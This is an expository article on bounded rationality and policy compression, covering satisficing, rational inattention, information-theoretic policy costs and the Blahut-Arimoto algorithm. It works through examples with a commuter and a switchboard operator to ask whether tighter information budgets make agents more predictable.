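# Bounded rationality and policy compression: whether a limited information budget makes agents simpler and more predictable

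## Information budgets, policies and predictability: the basic concepts

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when they lack the information, time or computing power to find the best option. An agent is anything that picks actions in response to its circumstances, such as a shopper, a rat in a maze, a firm setting prices or a computer program. Policy compression is a branch of the subject that expresses the limit as a number of bits. An agent that can take in only limited information about its situation has to treat some different situations alike, so it repeats the same behaviour across them. Whether other people can predict that behaviour more easily is a separate question.

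### From satisficing to a limit in bits

The economist Herbert Simon gave the field its name and its first models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options and can compute the best of them, with an agent whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms. One of his examples is a man selling a house who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so he cannot compare them all. He takes the first offer that reaches his price.

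Simon called this satisficing. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration level, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. The aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of searching. In 1955, Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100 each.

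Satisficing explains how an agent can stop searching, but it doesn't measure how limited the agent is. Another economist, Christopher Sims, supplied a measure in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), where actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity. Capacity is defined as in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In Sims's theory, called rational inattention, information is freely available, but the agent can absorb only part of it and chooses which part. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the example of a manager who sets a price under changing market conditions. If she attends mostly to periods of low demand, her prices are accurate in those periods and sloppy in the others. If she attends to nothing, she charges the same price all the time.

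Sims's agent, unlike Simon's, still optimises, but under a constraint. Simon thought this asked too much of the decision maker, who would have to estimate both the effort and the benefit of further search in a situation already too complex for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes constrained optimisation as the version that became commonplace in economics, where theorists claim only that people behave *as if* they solved the problem. Such a theory gives the best result that any agent could get from a given number of bits, but experiments are needed to show how close real agents come to it.

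### Measuring a policy in bits

Suppose a commuter lives in a town where it rains on half of all days, at random. The *state* is whatever in her situation bears on her choice, here whether it is rainy or dry. The *action* is taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the umbrella matches the weather and 0 if it does not. Her *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, if she takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it is dry, her average reward is 0.9 a day. Her action doesn't affect the next day's weather, but in longer problems the action also affects which state comes next. That is the usual setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards.

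Four quantities do most of the work from here on.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

*Conditional action entropy*, H(A|S), is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the state and the policy. For the commuter who gets it right nine times in ten, it is 0.47 bits, the same as the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

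*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]. The order of P and Q matters: encoding the nine-in-ten coin with a code built for a fair coin takes 0.53 extra bits per toss, while encoding a fair coin with a code built for the nine-in-ten coin takes 0.74. If P sometimes produces an outcome that has zero probability under Q, the divergence is infinite.

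*Mutual information*, I(S;A), is the number of bits about the state that the actions carry, on average per decision:

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/P(a)] = H(A) − H(A|S)

Here P(a) is the marginal action distribution, the frequency of each action across all states. The nine-in-ten commuter takes her umbrella on half of all days, so H(A) is 1 bit and I(S;A) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. I(S;A) is also the average KL divergence of the policy in each state from P(a). P(a) therefore acts as a default, and the agent uses information whenever its policy in a state differs from that default. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* calls I(S;A) *policy complexity* because it measures how strongly actions depend on states.

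Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, defines a channel as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and a conditional distribution of outputs given inputs. A policy fits this definition, with states as inputs and actions as outputs, so communication theory applies to it literally. If matching every state to its best action takes more bits than the agent has, the agent must make its policy depend less on the state, which *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, a paper on human choice, calls policy compression.

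Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average loss within a given limit. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) also considers the reverse problem, in which an agent has a fixed number of bits and must make the average loss as small as possible. The commuter needs 1 bit a day to be right every day. To be right on 90% of days she needs 0.53 bits, just over half as much, and on 75% of days she needs 0.19.

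These figures are minima, and it is easy to do worse. Suppose she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to look out of the window, and takes the umbrella whenever she has not looked. She is right on 75% of days, but her actions carry 0.31 bits about the weather where 0.19 would have been enough. (Fractions of a bit make sense because they are averages over many decisions.)

Bits measure the amount of information, not how hard it is to get. Sims gives three examples: whether a new drug beats the existing treatments, which of two packages customers prefer, and whether it is raining outside. If both answers to each question are equally likely beforehand, learning any of the answers provides one bit, even though the first requires a clinical trial and the last only requires stepping outside. An information budget is therefore the right model when the facts are readily available and the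 bottleneck is using them.

### Three budgets

An *information budget* is any upper limit, in bits, on the information an agent may use to choose or specify its behaviour. The literature gives similar names to three such limits that constrain different things.

A budget on *state information per decision* is an upper limit on I(S;A). *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* gives the example of a diner choosing lunch, who might weigh the nutritional content and price of each meal. A diner in a hurry who checks only whether the dish of the day costs less than ten pounds uses at most one bit of state information.

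A budget on *description length* limits the number of bits needed to write the whole policy down in some fixed language, much as the size of a card limits the instructions that can be left for a house-sitter. A policy can have a short description but high policy complexity, or the reverse. "Copy the four-digit meter reading onto the form" is a very short rule, yet if all readings are equally likely, each entry carries over 13 bits about the state. In contrast, suppose someone delivers leaflets using a list of 10,000 addresses, each marked yes or no in no particular pattern. Each decision carries at most one bit about the address, but most such lists have no description much shorter than 10,000 bits.

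A budget on *divergence from a reference policy* limits the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a default. For example, suppose a doctor prescribes one drug to 90% of patients with a certain complaint and another to the rest. A locum covering for that doctor diverges from the default by 0.74 bits per patient if they prescribe the two drugs equally often, and by zero bits if they keep the 90/10 split. The default may represent experience. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that draws options from a prior distribution, which reflects what it already knows about good choices, and accepts the first that passes a test. If the prior puts all its weight on the best option, the agent doesn't need to search.

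Staying close to a default makes behaviour simple only if the default is simple. The absent doctor's prescriptions may depend on a dozen details of each patient, so a locum who reproduces them exactly uses a lot of state information but none of the divergence budget. The two budgets coincide when the default is the agent's own marginal action distribution, because the average divergence then equals the policy complexity. None of the three limits restricts computing time, so a choice that carries only one bit of information about the state may still take hours to work out.

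### Two observers

Two people who know the commuter's policy want to predict what she will do. One sees the same weather she does, while the other can't see it and can go only by how often she carries an umbrella. The first person's remaining uncertainty about her action is H(A|S), and the second's is H(A). The difference, H(A) − H(A|S), is I(S;A), the policy complexity.

| Commuter's policy | Average reward | Policy complexity I(S;A) | Uncertainty if the observer sees the state, H(A\|S) | Uncertainty if not, H(A) |
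|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the weather every day | 1.0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Matches it on 90% of days | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Always takes the umbrella | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The top row and the bottom two rows don't fit the idea that simpler policies are more predictable. The bottom two policies ignore the weather completely and earn the same reward, but only one of them is perfectly predictable, whether or not the observer can see the weather. An observer who can see the weather can predict the top row's policy, the most complex in the table, with certainty, and cutting the agent's budget to 0.53 bits makes her *harder* for that observer to predict.

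A tighter information budget can make an agent's actions more predictable or less. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a paper on mice choosing between left and right, introduces the theory by contrasting a 3-bit policy that has low entropy over actions with a 1-bit policy that has high entropy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports both effects in one simulation, in which an agent was unsure how rewarding three options were. When the penalty for using information was low, the agent spread its choices over the options. At moderate penalties it settled on the option with the best expected reward, and at very high penalties it chose uniformly at random.

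The random stage probably comes from the algorithm, not from scarce information. Always taking the single best option uses no more information than choosing at random, and it gets more reward. The algorithm starts from uniform choice and runs for a set number of rounds, and a higher penalty on information makes each round change the policy less. An agent can therefore look random because it has not finished optimising, rather than because its information budget is small.

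### The claim in three steps

Models of limited information give good reason to expect that a tight budget narrows what an agent does. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that agents in models of rational inattention most often consider only a few actions, even when they could choose from a continuous range. For example, a seller who could charge any price alternates between a regular price and a sale price. If information is costly enough, the agent may consider only one action. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues, derives the same pattern from a limit on Shannon capacity. The actions take separate values and persist when the decision recurs.

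Simon, though, said in his 1978 lecture that the classical theory of perfect rationality lets an economist predict behaviour (correctly or not) without observing it, because the environment and the assumption of rationality together determine it. Theories of bounded rationality, he added, lack that simplicity. Knowing the goal and the situation is enough to predict what an ideal agent will do, but predicting a limited agent also requires knowing which differences it ignores.

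The claim under test is that a tighter information budget makes an agent easier for people to oversee, meaning to monitor and correct in time. It assumes that a tighter budget makes behaviour simpler, that simpler behaviour is easier to predict, and that predictable behaviour is easier to oversee.

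## Theory: deriving the best policy under a limit on state information

An agent with a budget of C bits per decision can still choose which differences between situations to spend them on. The best policy it can reach shows whether a tight budget really makes behaviour simpler. Suppose that states arrive with fixed probabilities P(s), and let Q(s,a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s. The agent has to choose π(a|s) so as to

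maximise Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), subject to I(S;A) ≤ C.

This formulation has the agent choose its policy directly and, without loss of generality, leaves out the signals it collects beforehand. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) proved that an optimal agent never collects two different signals that lead to the same action, because distinguishing them would use up information without changing what it does. The agent therefore needs to take in only as much information about the state as its actions carry.

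### The derivation

Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a price. The agent may use as much information as it likes, but each unit costs it λ units of reward, so it maximises

Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ I(S;A).

A high penalty λ has the same effect as a small C. The algebra is simpler with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so λ here is a penalty per nat. The results below are converted back to bits.

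Now move a little probability towards action a in state s. The average reward changes at the rate P(s)Q(s,a), and the information changes at the rate P(s) ln[π(a|s)/P(a)]. (The move also alters P(a), but the extra terms cancel.) The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so more of one action means less of another. At the best policy no such swap helps, which means that the net gain is the same for every action the agent uses in that state:

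Q(s,a) − λ ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] = a constant that depends only on s.

Writing β for 1/λ and solving for the policy gives

π(a|s) = P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ P(a) exp(βQ(s,a)).

The agent starts from its default P(a), multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward in the current state, and divides by Z(s) so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to zero, the factors are all close to 1, and the agent chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities in every state. When β is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action in each state. At intermediate values of β, an action can be likely because it has a high reward in this state or because the agent takes it often in other states.

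Economists know this as a logit formula. Matějka and McKay write the default as a weight added to each action's payoff. If all the actions look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, perhaps the most widely used model of choice among separate options.

### Solving for the default

The default P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over the states, so the policy and the default depend on each other, and the formula doesn't yet give a solution.

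Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, handle this by treating the default as a second unknown, q(a). For any policy, the average KL divergence from q equals I(S;A) + D(P‖q), where P is the policy's own marginal action distribution. The last term is zero when q equals P and positive otherwise, so the cheapest default for a policy is its own marginal. In general there is no closed-form solution for both unknowns together, but a simple procedure finds one numerically:

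1. Hold the default fixed and compute the policy from the formula.
2. Hold the policy fixed and set the default to the policy's average over states.
3. Repeat until neither changes.

This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who both published it in 1972. No step lowers the objective, and this problem has no local peaks where the algorithm could get stuck. It must start with some probability on every action, since an action that starts at zero stays there.

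As that last detail suggests, the formula has false solutions, because "always take action a" satisfies it for any a, however bad. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the condition that rules them out. At the optimum, the average of exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s) over the states is exactly 1 for every action the agent uses and at most 1 for every action it doesn't. Each round of the algorithm multiplies P(a) by this average, so P(a) stays constant for actions in use and shrinks towards zero for actions whose average is below 1.

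### A worked example

A switchboard operator receives three equally common kinds of call: bills (s1), refunds (s2) and faults (s3). The accounts desk (a1) deals with bills and refunds, and the engineers (a2) deal with faults. The sales desk (a3) can't help with any of them. A correct transfer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Identifying the call exactly would take log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Perfect routing takes only 0.918 bits, the entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split, because the operator never needs to distinguish billing calls from refund calls. Those two states have the same rewards for every action, so the formula gives them the same policy.

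With β = ln 9, the right desk gets a factor of 9 and each wrong desk gets a factor of 1. The algorithm starts from an even default and runs as follows.

| Round | P(a1), accounts | P(a2), engineers | P(a3), sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.312 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.301 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 0.708 | 0.292 | 0 |

At the limit, the operator sends 95.6% of bills and refunds to the right desk but only 78.8% of faults, which averages out at 90%. Whichever of the two desks receives a call, there is a 90% chance that it belongs there. This reduces the uncertainty about whether the call was a fault from 0.918 bits to 0.469, so the policy uses 0.449 bits of information. The operator therefore earns 90% of the maximum reward with about half the information that perfect routing would need. An operator who was right 90% of the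 time on every kind of call would earn the same reward but use 0.479 bits. The best policy uses less because it makes most of its mistakes on faults, which belong at the desk that should get fewer calls.

The same steps work for other values of β. When k = exp(β) is above 2, the average reward is k/(k+1), the operator sends (2k−1)/(3k−3) of all calls to accounts, and the policy complexity is 0.918 bits minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability k/(k+1). The share going to accounts reaches 1 at k = 2 and, by Caplin and colleagues' condition, stays at 1 for smaller k. If every call goes to accounts, the average for the engineers is 2/(3k) + k/3, which is at most 1 for any k between 1 and 2. So for β up to ln 2, the best policy is to send every call to accounts.

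| β | Price of a bit, in reward | Policy complexity I(S;A) | Average reward | Bills and refunds sent correctly | Faults sent correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 or less | 1 or more | 0 bits | 0.667 | 100% | 0% |
| ln 3 | 0.63 | 0.107 bits | 0.75 | 93.8% | 37.5% |
| ln 4 | 0.50 | 0.196 bits | 0.80 | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| ln 9 | 0.32 | 0.449 bits | 0.90 | 95.6% | 78.8% |
| ln 19 | 0.24 | 0.632 bits | 0.95 | 97.6% | 89.7% |
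| ln 99 | 0.15 | 0.838 bits | 0.99 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.918 bits | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The columns for policy complexity and average reward trace the *reward-complexity frontier*, the highest average reward attainable at each level of policy complexity. The slope of this curve is the reward gained per additional bit. The first 0.1 bits raise the reward by about 0.08, while the last 0.08 bits raise it by only 0.01.

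Stopping the algorithm early can give misleading results. At β = 0.01 the best policy never uses the engineers, but after 100 rounds from an even split, the algorithm's policy still sends them about 70% as many calls as it sends to accounts. This supports the earlier suspicion that choices look random under a very high penalty on information because the optimisation hasn't finished.

### Options that drop out

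The operator never uses the sales desk because it is useless. The engineers are the right choice for a third of all calls, but the operator never uses them either if the penalty on information is at least one unit of reward per bit.

Caplin and colleagues call the options that an agent uses its consideration set, and they show that this set typically leaves out many options. They give an exact rule for problems in which exactly one of several options is good. If the options are ranked from most to least likely to be the good one, the agent considers the Kth option only if its probability is higher than the combined probability of the first K options divided by K + δ, where δ = exp(β × the gain from a good choice) − 1.

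If five options have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of being the good one, and δ is 1, the second option needs a probability above 70/3 = 23.3% to be considered. It has 30%, so the agent considers it. The third needs more than 85/4 = 21.25% but has only 15%, so the agent ignores the last three options, even though there is a 30% chance that the good one is among them. The agent chooses the first option 71% of the time and the second 29%, which favours the first by more than the 40-to-30 ratio of their probabilities.

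However, a tighter budget can also bring back an option that the agent had stopped considering. Caplin and colleagues also describe a consumer choosing between a safe product of known value and several risky ones. When information is very easy to acquire, she takes the safe product if all the risky ones turn out badly. As information gets harder to acquire and her budget shrinks, she at first considers only the risky products, but eventually she may take the safe one without looking at the others.

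The probability of choosing an option also depends on which other options are available. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. This can't happen in any random utility model, the standard family in which people choose whichever option has the highest payoff plus random noise. Their agent also treats duplicates differently from an ordinary logit model. If the company opened a second, identical accounts desk, the logit would predict more calls to accounts overall, an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Under an information budget the total stays the same, because only the combined default probability of the two desks affects the solution.

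So far the actions have been separate options, but a limited budget can also leave much of a continuous range unused. Matějka and McKay credit Matějka and Sims (2010) with showing that an agent free to choose any value in a range may use only a few, and Jung, Kim and colleagues later derived the same pattern from a capacity limit. The condition on unused actions explains why. An action is used only if the average of exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s) equals exactly 1. That average varies smoothly with the action and usually equals 1 only at isolated points.

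Suppose a seller's ideal price is equally likely to be anywhere between £10 and £11, and she loses the square of the gap between her price and the ideal. The condition implies that for β up to 6, her best policy is to charge £10.50 every time. Above that, she uses more than one price. The well-known exception is an ideal price that follows a normal distribution, again with a squared loss, where a seller who uses any information at all varies her price continuously instead of choosing among separate prices.

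### Groups of states that appear as the budget grows

With a budget of zero bits, the operator treats all calls alike. Once β passes ln 2, she begins to separate faults from the other calls, but she never separates bills from refunds, however large her budget. Her policy contains an abstraction, a grouping of states that ignores differences within each group. With more states and more desks, groups can keep dividing as β rises.

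Tim Genewein and colleagues studied abstractions of this kind in 2015, and Gottwald and Braun extended their work to systems of several limited agents, in which one unit can select the default that another starts from. At the switchboard, a recorded menu might divide callers into existing and new customers before an operator picks up. Each operator would then need information only to depart from the default that suits her group. Across a wide range of tasks and limits, Gottwald and Braun found that arrangements with specialised units below and coordinating units above generally did better than others.

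Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, puts one limit on information about states and another on information about actions. Separate limits help when the same move has different names in different states. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means the right leg when the left is planted, and vice versa. Rosas proves an upper bound on the error in a learner's value estimates. The bound has two parts, the error in solving the simplified problem and the error caused by simplifying it. Rosas therefore proposes starting with coarse groups and refining them once the solving error has fallen to the size of the simplification error. In tests on small problems, agents came close to the best possible performance with much of the state and action information removed.

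### Keeping the default fixed

In Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's version, the agent's default is a fixed distribution q(a), and the limit is a budget on how far the policy diverges from it. The agent maximises the average reward minus λ times the average KL divergence from q, a quantity called free energy, a name borrowed from physics. The best policy has the same form as before, with q(a) in place of P(a). Because q is known in advance, the policy can be calculated directly, without iteration.

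If the operator's default is fixed and even over the three desks, and β stays at ln 9, she makes the right transfer 82% of the time rather than 90% and sends one call in eleven to the sales desk. Her actions carry 0.436 bits about the calls, but the penalty counts 0.719. The extra 0.284 bits come from the badly chosen default.

As β falls towards zero, the operator with the fixed default transfers calls increasingly at random and her earnings approach 1/3, whereas an operator with an adjusted default would send every call to accounts and earn 2/3. With a fixed default, every option with positive probability under q also keeps some probability at any finite β. The results on dropped options therefore hold only for agents that have adapted their default to the problem.

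### Limited choice as interrupted search

Simon's objection to constrained optimisation applies here too, since weighing reward against the effort of thinking itself takes thought. Accounting for that extra thought takes still more, and so on without end.

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by denying that the agent weighs the resources it uses. The agent tries to maximise reward, runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee, and acts on whatever it has found by then. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, add that the interrupted agent looks to an outside observer as if it had been maximising free energy. On this reading, λ is part of the observer's description of the agent, and the theory doesn't require the agent to calculate mutual information.

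The search can be simple. Suppose the operator picks a desk at random from her default and accepts it if it is right. If it is wrong, she accepts it with probability 1/9 and otherwise picks again. With the even default, she ends up with the right desk 9 times out of 11, exactly as the free-energy formula predicts, after 2.45 picks on average. A well-adapted default makes her both quicker and more accurate. With the adjusted default from the worked example, she needs only 1.8 picks on average and is right 90% of the time.

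Ortega and colleagues also use search to explain why the cost should be logarithmic. An agent that samples options at random until it hits a target needs 1/p samples on average, where p is the fraction of options that the target makes up. They require the cost to depend continuously on p, to be higher for smaller targets, and to add up across the stages of a search, such as narrowing the options to a quarter and then to half of what is left. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three. A target that makes up one-eighth of the options takes 8 samples on average and has a cost of 3 bits.

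Each extra bit doubles the average number of samples, so going from 10 bits to 11 raises the average from 1,024 to 2,048. If the agent is short of time, a measure of effort proportional to bits badly understates how long a difficult search takes.

The formula also doesn't prove that an agent is short of information. Ortega and Lee derive the same policy from a game against an imaginary adversary who can reduce the payoff of each option but incurs a steeply rising penalty for doing so. The agent spreads its choices to protect itself, so caution could produce the same behaviour as limited capacity. They also point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises.

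### Whether mutual information is the right cost

In a 1998 passage that Stevens (2022) quotes in lecture slides, Sims argued that information theory lets economists keep the appealing idea that people respond to imperfect signals, without pretending that the data are hard to observe or giving up on optimisation. This explains why economists wanted some limit on information, but not why the limit should apply to I(S;A) in particular.

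The strongest reason for measuring state information by I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions, comes from coding. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) considers a decision-maker who sees each visitor to a website and tells a remote controller which advertisement to show, over a link that carries a limited number of bits per visitor. When the decision-maker encodes the instructions for a very large number of visitors in one message, conveying a policy takes a minimum of exactly I(S;A) bits per visitor. For smaller numbers of visitors, I(S;A) is only a lower bound.

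Pase and colleagues also show that the decision-maker can't learn to match the best choices in the long run if the link carries fewer bits per visitor than the entropy of the best advertisement across visitors. For the operator, that entropy is 0.918 bits. In one of their simulations there were 16 types of visitor but only two advertisements worth showing, so one bit per visitor was enough, whereas identifying the visitor's type would have taken four. The best method sorted the 16 types into two groups and transmitted only the group. It did better than a decision-maker with an unlimited link. A second grouping method, which measured the differences between policies in another way, failed to reach the best policy. These results are averages over five runs.

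A switchboard operator can't wait for a thousand calls and transfer them all together. For a single call with no shared randomness, a message that makes any distinction needs at least one whole bit. The frontier is therefore an upper limit on what agents can achieve, and agents that make decisions one at a time may fall well short of it even when they are careful.

Resource use can also be measured in other ways. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) assume that deciding means shifting probability from less likely options to more likely ones, and that every such shift uses resources. Many measures fit that description, and the right one depends on the decision process. For example, finding a name in an unsorted list of 1,024 takes about 500 comparisons on average, while finding it in a sorted list by repeated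 halving takes about 10, although both searches remove the same amount of uncertainty.

KL divergence stands out in their analysis when an agent splits a decision into stages, say by choosing a department and then a person within it. With KL divergence, the stages together use exactly as many resources as deciding in one go. With the other divergence measures they study, deciding in one go uses at least as many resources as the stages together, so splitting the decision can save resources. They suggest, cautiously, that KL divergence may represent the minimum resources a decision requires, whatever strategy the agent uses.

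The choice of information cost affects the predicted behaviour. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that the logit form comes from Shannon's measure. For a given prior over states, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any model in a broad class where each option's value includes random noise. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, also set out to generalise the Shannon cost.

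The operator will treat bills and refunds alike under any penalty for telling them apart, because the distinction doesn't increase her reward. But the figure of 0.449 bits and the cut-off at ln 2 both depend on Shannon's formula.

### When actions change which states come next

The derivation assumed that P(s) and Q(s,a) stay fixed while the agent adjusts its policy. That is reasonable for telephone calls, which arrive regardless of what the operator did with the last one. In a maze or a long negotiation, each action affects which situations come up later, and Q(s,a) has to include later rewards, which depend on how the agent will behave from then on. Arumugam and colleagues point out that P(s) and Q(s,a), the two inputs to the rate-distortion problem, then change whenever the policy does.

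To deal with this, some researchers fix the distribution of states in advance, and others use the distribution that the policy produces. Arumugam and colleagues report that the two approaches tend to give similar results in practice, with policies approaching the best unrestricted one as the budget grows. The guarantee of finding the best policy is weaker, though. When Gottwald and Braun link several decisions in a chain, the alternating algorithm still converges, but it may converge to a solution that is better only than similar ones.

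An agent in this position can also save information by seeking out situations where the same action is usually right. A driver who can pay little attention may take the motorway, where staying in lane is usually right, instead of back streets that require a decision at every corner. The limit then affects which route the driver takes as well as how the driver reacts along the way, and the single-decision formula can't represent the effect on the route.

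Ortega and Lee mention another approach, based on the fact that a long sequence of decisions is equivalent to choosing a complete policy at the start. The single-step mathematics then applies without change, with whole policies as the "actions". However, the budget now limits how carefully the agent picks a policy, rather than how much state information it uses in each decision.

### Compressing the model of the world instead

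The theory so far assumes that the agent knows how rewarding each action is. A learner has to find this out, and learning everything about a complicated environment may take more information than it can collect. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies the rate-distortion calculation to learning, so that the agent compresses its model of the world rather than its policy.

They illustrate the problem with an environment made of many components running side by side, in which the nth can contribute a reward of at most 1/n. A standard method called posterior sampling uses the agent's current beliefs to draw at random one possible version of the whole environment, acts as if that version were true, and updates the beliefs with what happens. It keeps trying to learn every component, including the thousandth, which can add at most 1/1000 to the reward. An agent with limited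 capacity would do better to learn the first few and ignore the rest.

To decide what to leave out, the agent needs a measure of how much a simplified model M̃ loses compared with the true environment M. One measure is the square of the largest difference between the two models in the long-run value of any action in any state, assuming the best behaviour afterwards under each model. The agent then looks for the simplified model that keeps the fewest bits about the true one, I(M;M̃), while holding the average loss below a limit D. It can drop a detail at no loss if that detail doesn't affect the value of any action. The agent repeats the calculation with its updated beliefs in each round of learning, so its target model can become more detailed as its knowledge grows.

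Arumugam and colleagues give the resulting guarantee. Over K episodes of H steps each, the agent's expected total shortfall from the best policy is at most

√(Γ K R) + 2K(H+1)√D,

where R is the number of bits (strictly nats, in the proofs) needed to identify the simplified model and Γ is a finite constant. The first part comes from learning. It grows with the square root of K, so its share per episode shrinks towards zero. The second part is the price of the simplification, and it stays the same in every episode. With ten steps per episode, keeping it below 0.22 per episode requires √D to be at most 0.01. A tighter capacity limit lowers R and raises D, so the agent learns sooner and settles for less.

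Compressing the model does not directly limit I(S;A). A driver whose map shows only main roads has much less to learn than one with a complete map, but she may still take a different turning at every junction depending on the traffic, so her policy can use as much information about the current situation as before.

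## Theory: when a simpler policy is also easier to predict

A budget on state information makes the best policy simpler, in the sense that its actions carry fewer bits about the state. How predictable the policy is also depends on how randomly the agent chooses once the state is known. Rearranging the definition of mutual information separates the two:

H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

As before, H(A) is the uncertainty about the action for an observer who can't see the state. H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who can see it, because the choice itself is noisy.

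A budget of C bits limits only I(S;A), and the noise can be anywhere between zero and log₂ of the number of actions. The coin-tossing commuter used no information about the weather, yet neither observer could predict her. With eight actions, a policy that chose uniformly at random would leave every observer with 3 bits of uncertainty, the maximum.

The budget does guarantee something if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it assigns a single action to each state. H(A|S) is then zero, so H(A) equals the policy complexity and can't exceed C. An observer who knows nothing about the state and always guesses the most common action will be right at least a fraction 2^(−C) of the time, which is half the time for a budget of one bit. (Entropy is the average of −log₂ P(a), and the average can't be below the smallest value, which belongs to the most common action.)

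Unfortunately, the best policy under a budget is usually not deterministic. Substituting the identity into the agent's objective shows why:

average reward − λ I(S;A) = average reward − λ H(A) + λ H(A|S)

For a given H(A), each extra unit of noise reduces the agent's information penalty by λ. Tossing a coin between two options takes less information than working out which one is right. The switchboard operator with 0.449 bits per call gets 90% of transfers right by choosing partly at random. With a deterministic policy, she could stay within that budget only by sending every call to the same desk, and she would get at most 67% right.

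### Two switchboards compared

At the original switchboard, bills and refunds share a desk. Suppose the company opens a separate desk for refunds, so that each of the three kinds of call has its own desk. All three remain equally common, and a correct transfer still earns 1.

Known formulas give the figures for both cases. Routing calls in the original switchboard is equivalent to encoding flips of a biased coin, because all that matters is whether a call is a fault. The formula for such a coin in *Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over Unknown Channels* (2026) confirms the earlier figures of 0.449 bits and 29.2% of calls going to the engineers.

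*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) describes the formula as the entropy of the source minus the entropy of the noise. The entropy of the noise is 0.469 bits, the uncertainty about the call for someone who sees only which desk received it. This differs from H(A|S), the uncertainty about the desk for someone who sees the call, which is 0.422 bits.

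*Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (2025) notes that a closed formula also exists for any number of equally likely symbols. For three symbols, the minimum at an error rate of d is log₂ 3 − h(d) − d bits, where h(d) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability d. The last term appears because a misdirected call can go to either of two wrong desks, which adds one bit of uncertainty per mistake.

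| Switchboard | Average reward | Policy complexity I(S;A) | Uncertainty if the observer sees the call, H(A\|S) | Uncertainty if not, H(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared desk, no limit | 1 | 0.918 bits | 0 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Shared desk | 0.90 | 0.449 bits | 0.422 bits | 0.871 bits |
| Shared desk | 0.79 | 0.174 bits | 0.570 bits | 0.744 bits |
| Shared desk, zero budget | 0.667 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
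| Separate desks, no limit | 1 | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Separate desks | 0.90 | 1.016 bits | 0.569 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Separate desks | 0.72 | 0.450 bits | 1.135 bits | 1.585 bits |
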